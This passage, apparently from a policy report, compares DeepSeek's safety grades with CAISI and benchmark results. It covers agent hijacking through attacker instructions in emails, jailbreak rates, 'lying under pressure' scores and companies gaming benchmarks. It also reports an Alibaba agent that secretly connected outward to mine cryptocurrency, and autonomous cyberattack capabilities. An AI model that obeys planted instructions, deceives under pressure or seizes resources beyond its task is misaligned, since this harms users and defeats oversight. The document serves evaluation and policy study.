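The second row covers agent hijacking, in which an AI agent working for a user follows an attacker's instructions contained in something it reads, such as an email. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This weakness differs from answering harmful questions because the user has asked for nothing wrong and is the victim.

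R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, although V3.1 was almost three months newer. DeepSeek's models therefore did not become more secure with each release, even though the company's grade in the Index rose over the same period.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This finding matters to people who rely on the models for information, but it has little to do with the dangers most safety frameworks cover.

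### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST describes the work as part of an effort to secure and advance American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the results, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

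That interest could affect which tests CAISI chooses and which results it emphasises. It gives less reason to doubt the jailbreak figure, because DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without its filter produced a similar figure, 85.9 per cent. R1 also ranked near the bottom in the Center for AI Safety's test of attacks on agents, which has no connection with the Commerce Department.

CAISI has since published findings less favorable to American companies. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model cost less to use than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It also concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be about two months. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which limits its ability to choose tests that make DeepSeek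 look bad.

That evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether V4 was safer than the models CAISI had tested in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides some evidence because it included DeepSeek V4 as a comparison model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than those models, though many more than the American models. V4 therefore appears to have been less secure than both GLM-5.2 and the American models.

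The comparison with American models needs care because CAISI tested the Chinese models without extra filters and the American models with their companies' filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public gets them. The comparison is fair for someone who plans to run V4 on their own computers, but DeepSeek's own service might do better. CAISI acknowledged that testing through the companies' services could give different results.

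### Did DeepSeek's models improve?

V4 was better than R1 at refusing harmful requests, but the institute's benchmarks show little or no improvement in some more serious weaknesses.

| Test | Better result | R1, December 2025 | V4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Higher | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | Higher | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| BBQ (social bias) | Higher | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| HELM Safety average, including the two tests above | Higher | 0.87 | 0.80 |
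| TrustLLM average | Higher | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Attacks on agents | Lower | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Hazardous virology questions | Lower | 100 | 100 |
| Overconfidence | Lower | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| Lying under pressure | Lower | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmful actions in text adventures | Lower | 15.4 | 26.2 |

The largest gain was on AIR-Bench, where V4 appropriately refused 70 per cent of requests about system and operational risks, such as cyberattacks, up from 28 per cent for R1. Its overall score was slightly better than the 0.77 that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each received.

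The fall in DeepSeek's HELM Safety average is less worrying than it looks, because it comes entirely from BBQ. Random guessing on BBQ's three-option questions would score about 0.33, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 and Mistral's model 0.14. Scores that low suggest some models gave answers in a form the automatic marking didn't accept, and V4 may have had the same problem. The institute's average for Gemini appears to leave BBQ out, while V4's includes it. On the other four tests, DeepSeek's average rose from 0.84 for R1 to about 0.88 for V4, just ahead of Gemini.

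V4 did not improve on the tests covering attacks on agents and virology. It refused none of the virology questions, which experts had selected as ones a model should refuse. These two tests are closer than most of the others to the harms that worry governments, since one involves a model acting on a user's behalf and the other involves expert knowledge of viruses.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported a similar contrast in *Security Stress Test*. They found that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request they sent through DeepSeek's own developer service, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing.

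DeepSeek's grades did not follow these changes. Its overall grade rose in December 2025, even though R1 was still the flagship. It fell in July 2026, although V4 did better than R1 on several tests and worse on a few. The grade for current harms also fell, though it is supposed to reflect behaviour.

The institute said that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the others on the benchmarks. This fits Mistral, which came last on all four sets, but exaggerates DeepSeek's results. V4 came fifth of eight on AIR-Bench, tied with Google DeepMind and xAI on TrustLLM, and was within 0.01 of Z.ai on HELM Safety. It came seventh on the Center's set, partly because of Alibaba's missing result. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C- for current harms, so the benchmark averages alone don't justify grading DeepSeek a full point lower. Reviewers may have given more weight to DeepSeek's results on agents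 or to its exposed database.

None of these results covers V4.1-Flash, which has since replaced V4-Pro on DeepSeek's service.

### Harm outside the laboratory

Serious incidents are another measure of behaviour besides benchmarks, and the institute gave its July 2026 reviewers a list of them. OpenAI's entry was among the longest, even though the company came second for practice and did well on most of the benchmarks. It included lawsuits from families who say ChatGPT contributed to their children's deaths, and a shooting in Canada by an attacker whose account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier without telling the police. DeepSeek's entry had only the exposed database and some cyberattacks on the company itself.

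This doesn't show that DeepSeek's models are safer. ChatGPT is far more widely used in countries where such cases reach the courts and the press, and the institute didn't adjust for the number of users. Some incidents are known only because a company reported them. Alibaba reported that, during training, an experimental agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's own firewall detected the activity. If something similar happened at DeepSeek, outsiders might never find out.

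### Why practice and behaviour can differ

Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a company can improve refusals without changing how it manages severe risks. For example, DeepSeek could raise V4's AIR-Bench score by training it on more examples of harmful requests, without setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities or giving anyone the power to stop a release. Reviewers in December 2025 warned that benchmarks were narrow and that companies sometimes gamed them. One thought passing such tests should count only as proof of basic functionality.

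A model can also learn to recognise harmful wording but still help with harmful tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks but never refused to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). V4 similarly refused every direct request in the study by Struppek and colleagues, which covered biological weapons among other subjects, but answered all the technical virology questions in the Center's test. A high refusal score is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled user could get from the model.

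A company's practices are also a weaker guide to its models' behaviour when the weights are open, because the company's filters don't cover downloaded copies and users can remove the models' refusals. CAISI did not test altered models, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

Some practices, such as following a safety framework, matter most when a model becomes dangerously capable. The Future of Life Institute reports that one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. It lists Mythos among the systems that their developers considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions. A decision to restrict a model doesn't show up in the benchmark scores of the models the company releases.

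DeepSeek may soon face decisions of this kind. V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, and other Chinese developers have already gone further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of a model that its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release with open weights. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would often be harder to attack.

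For a model that can do this, the developer's decision before release matters more than its score on a refusal benchmark, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. DeepSeek's new policy of testing models without filters before releasing their weights is aimed at this problem. The policy could prevent serious harm without raising V4.1-Flash's AIR-Bench score.
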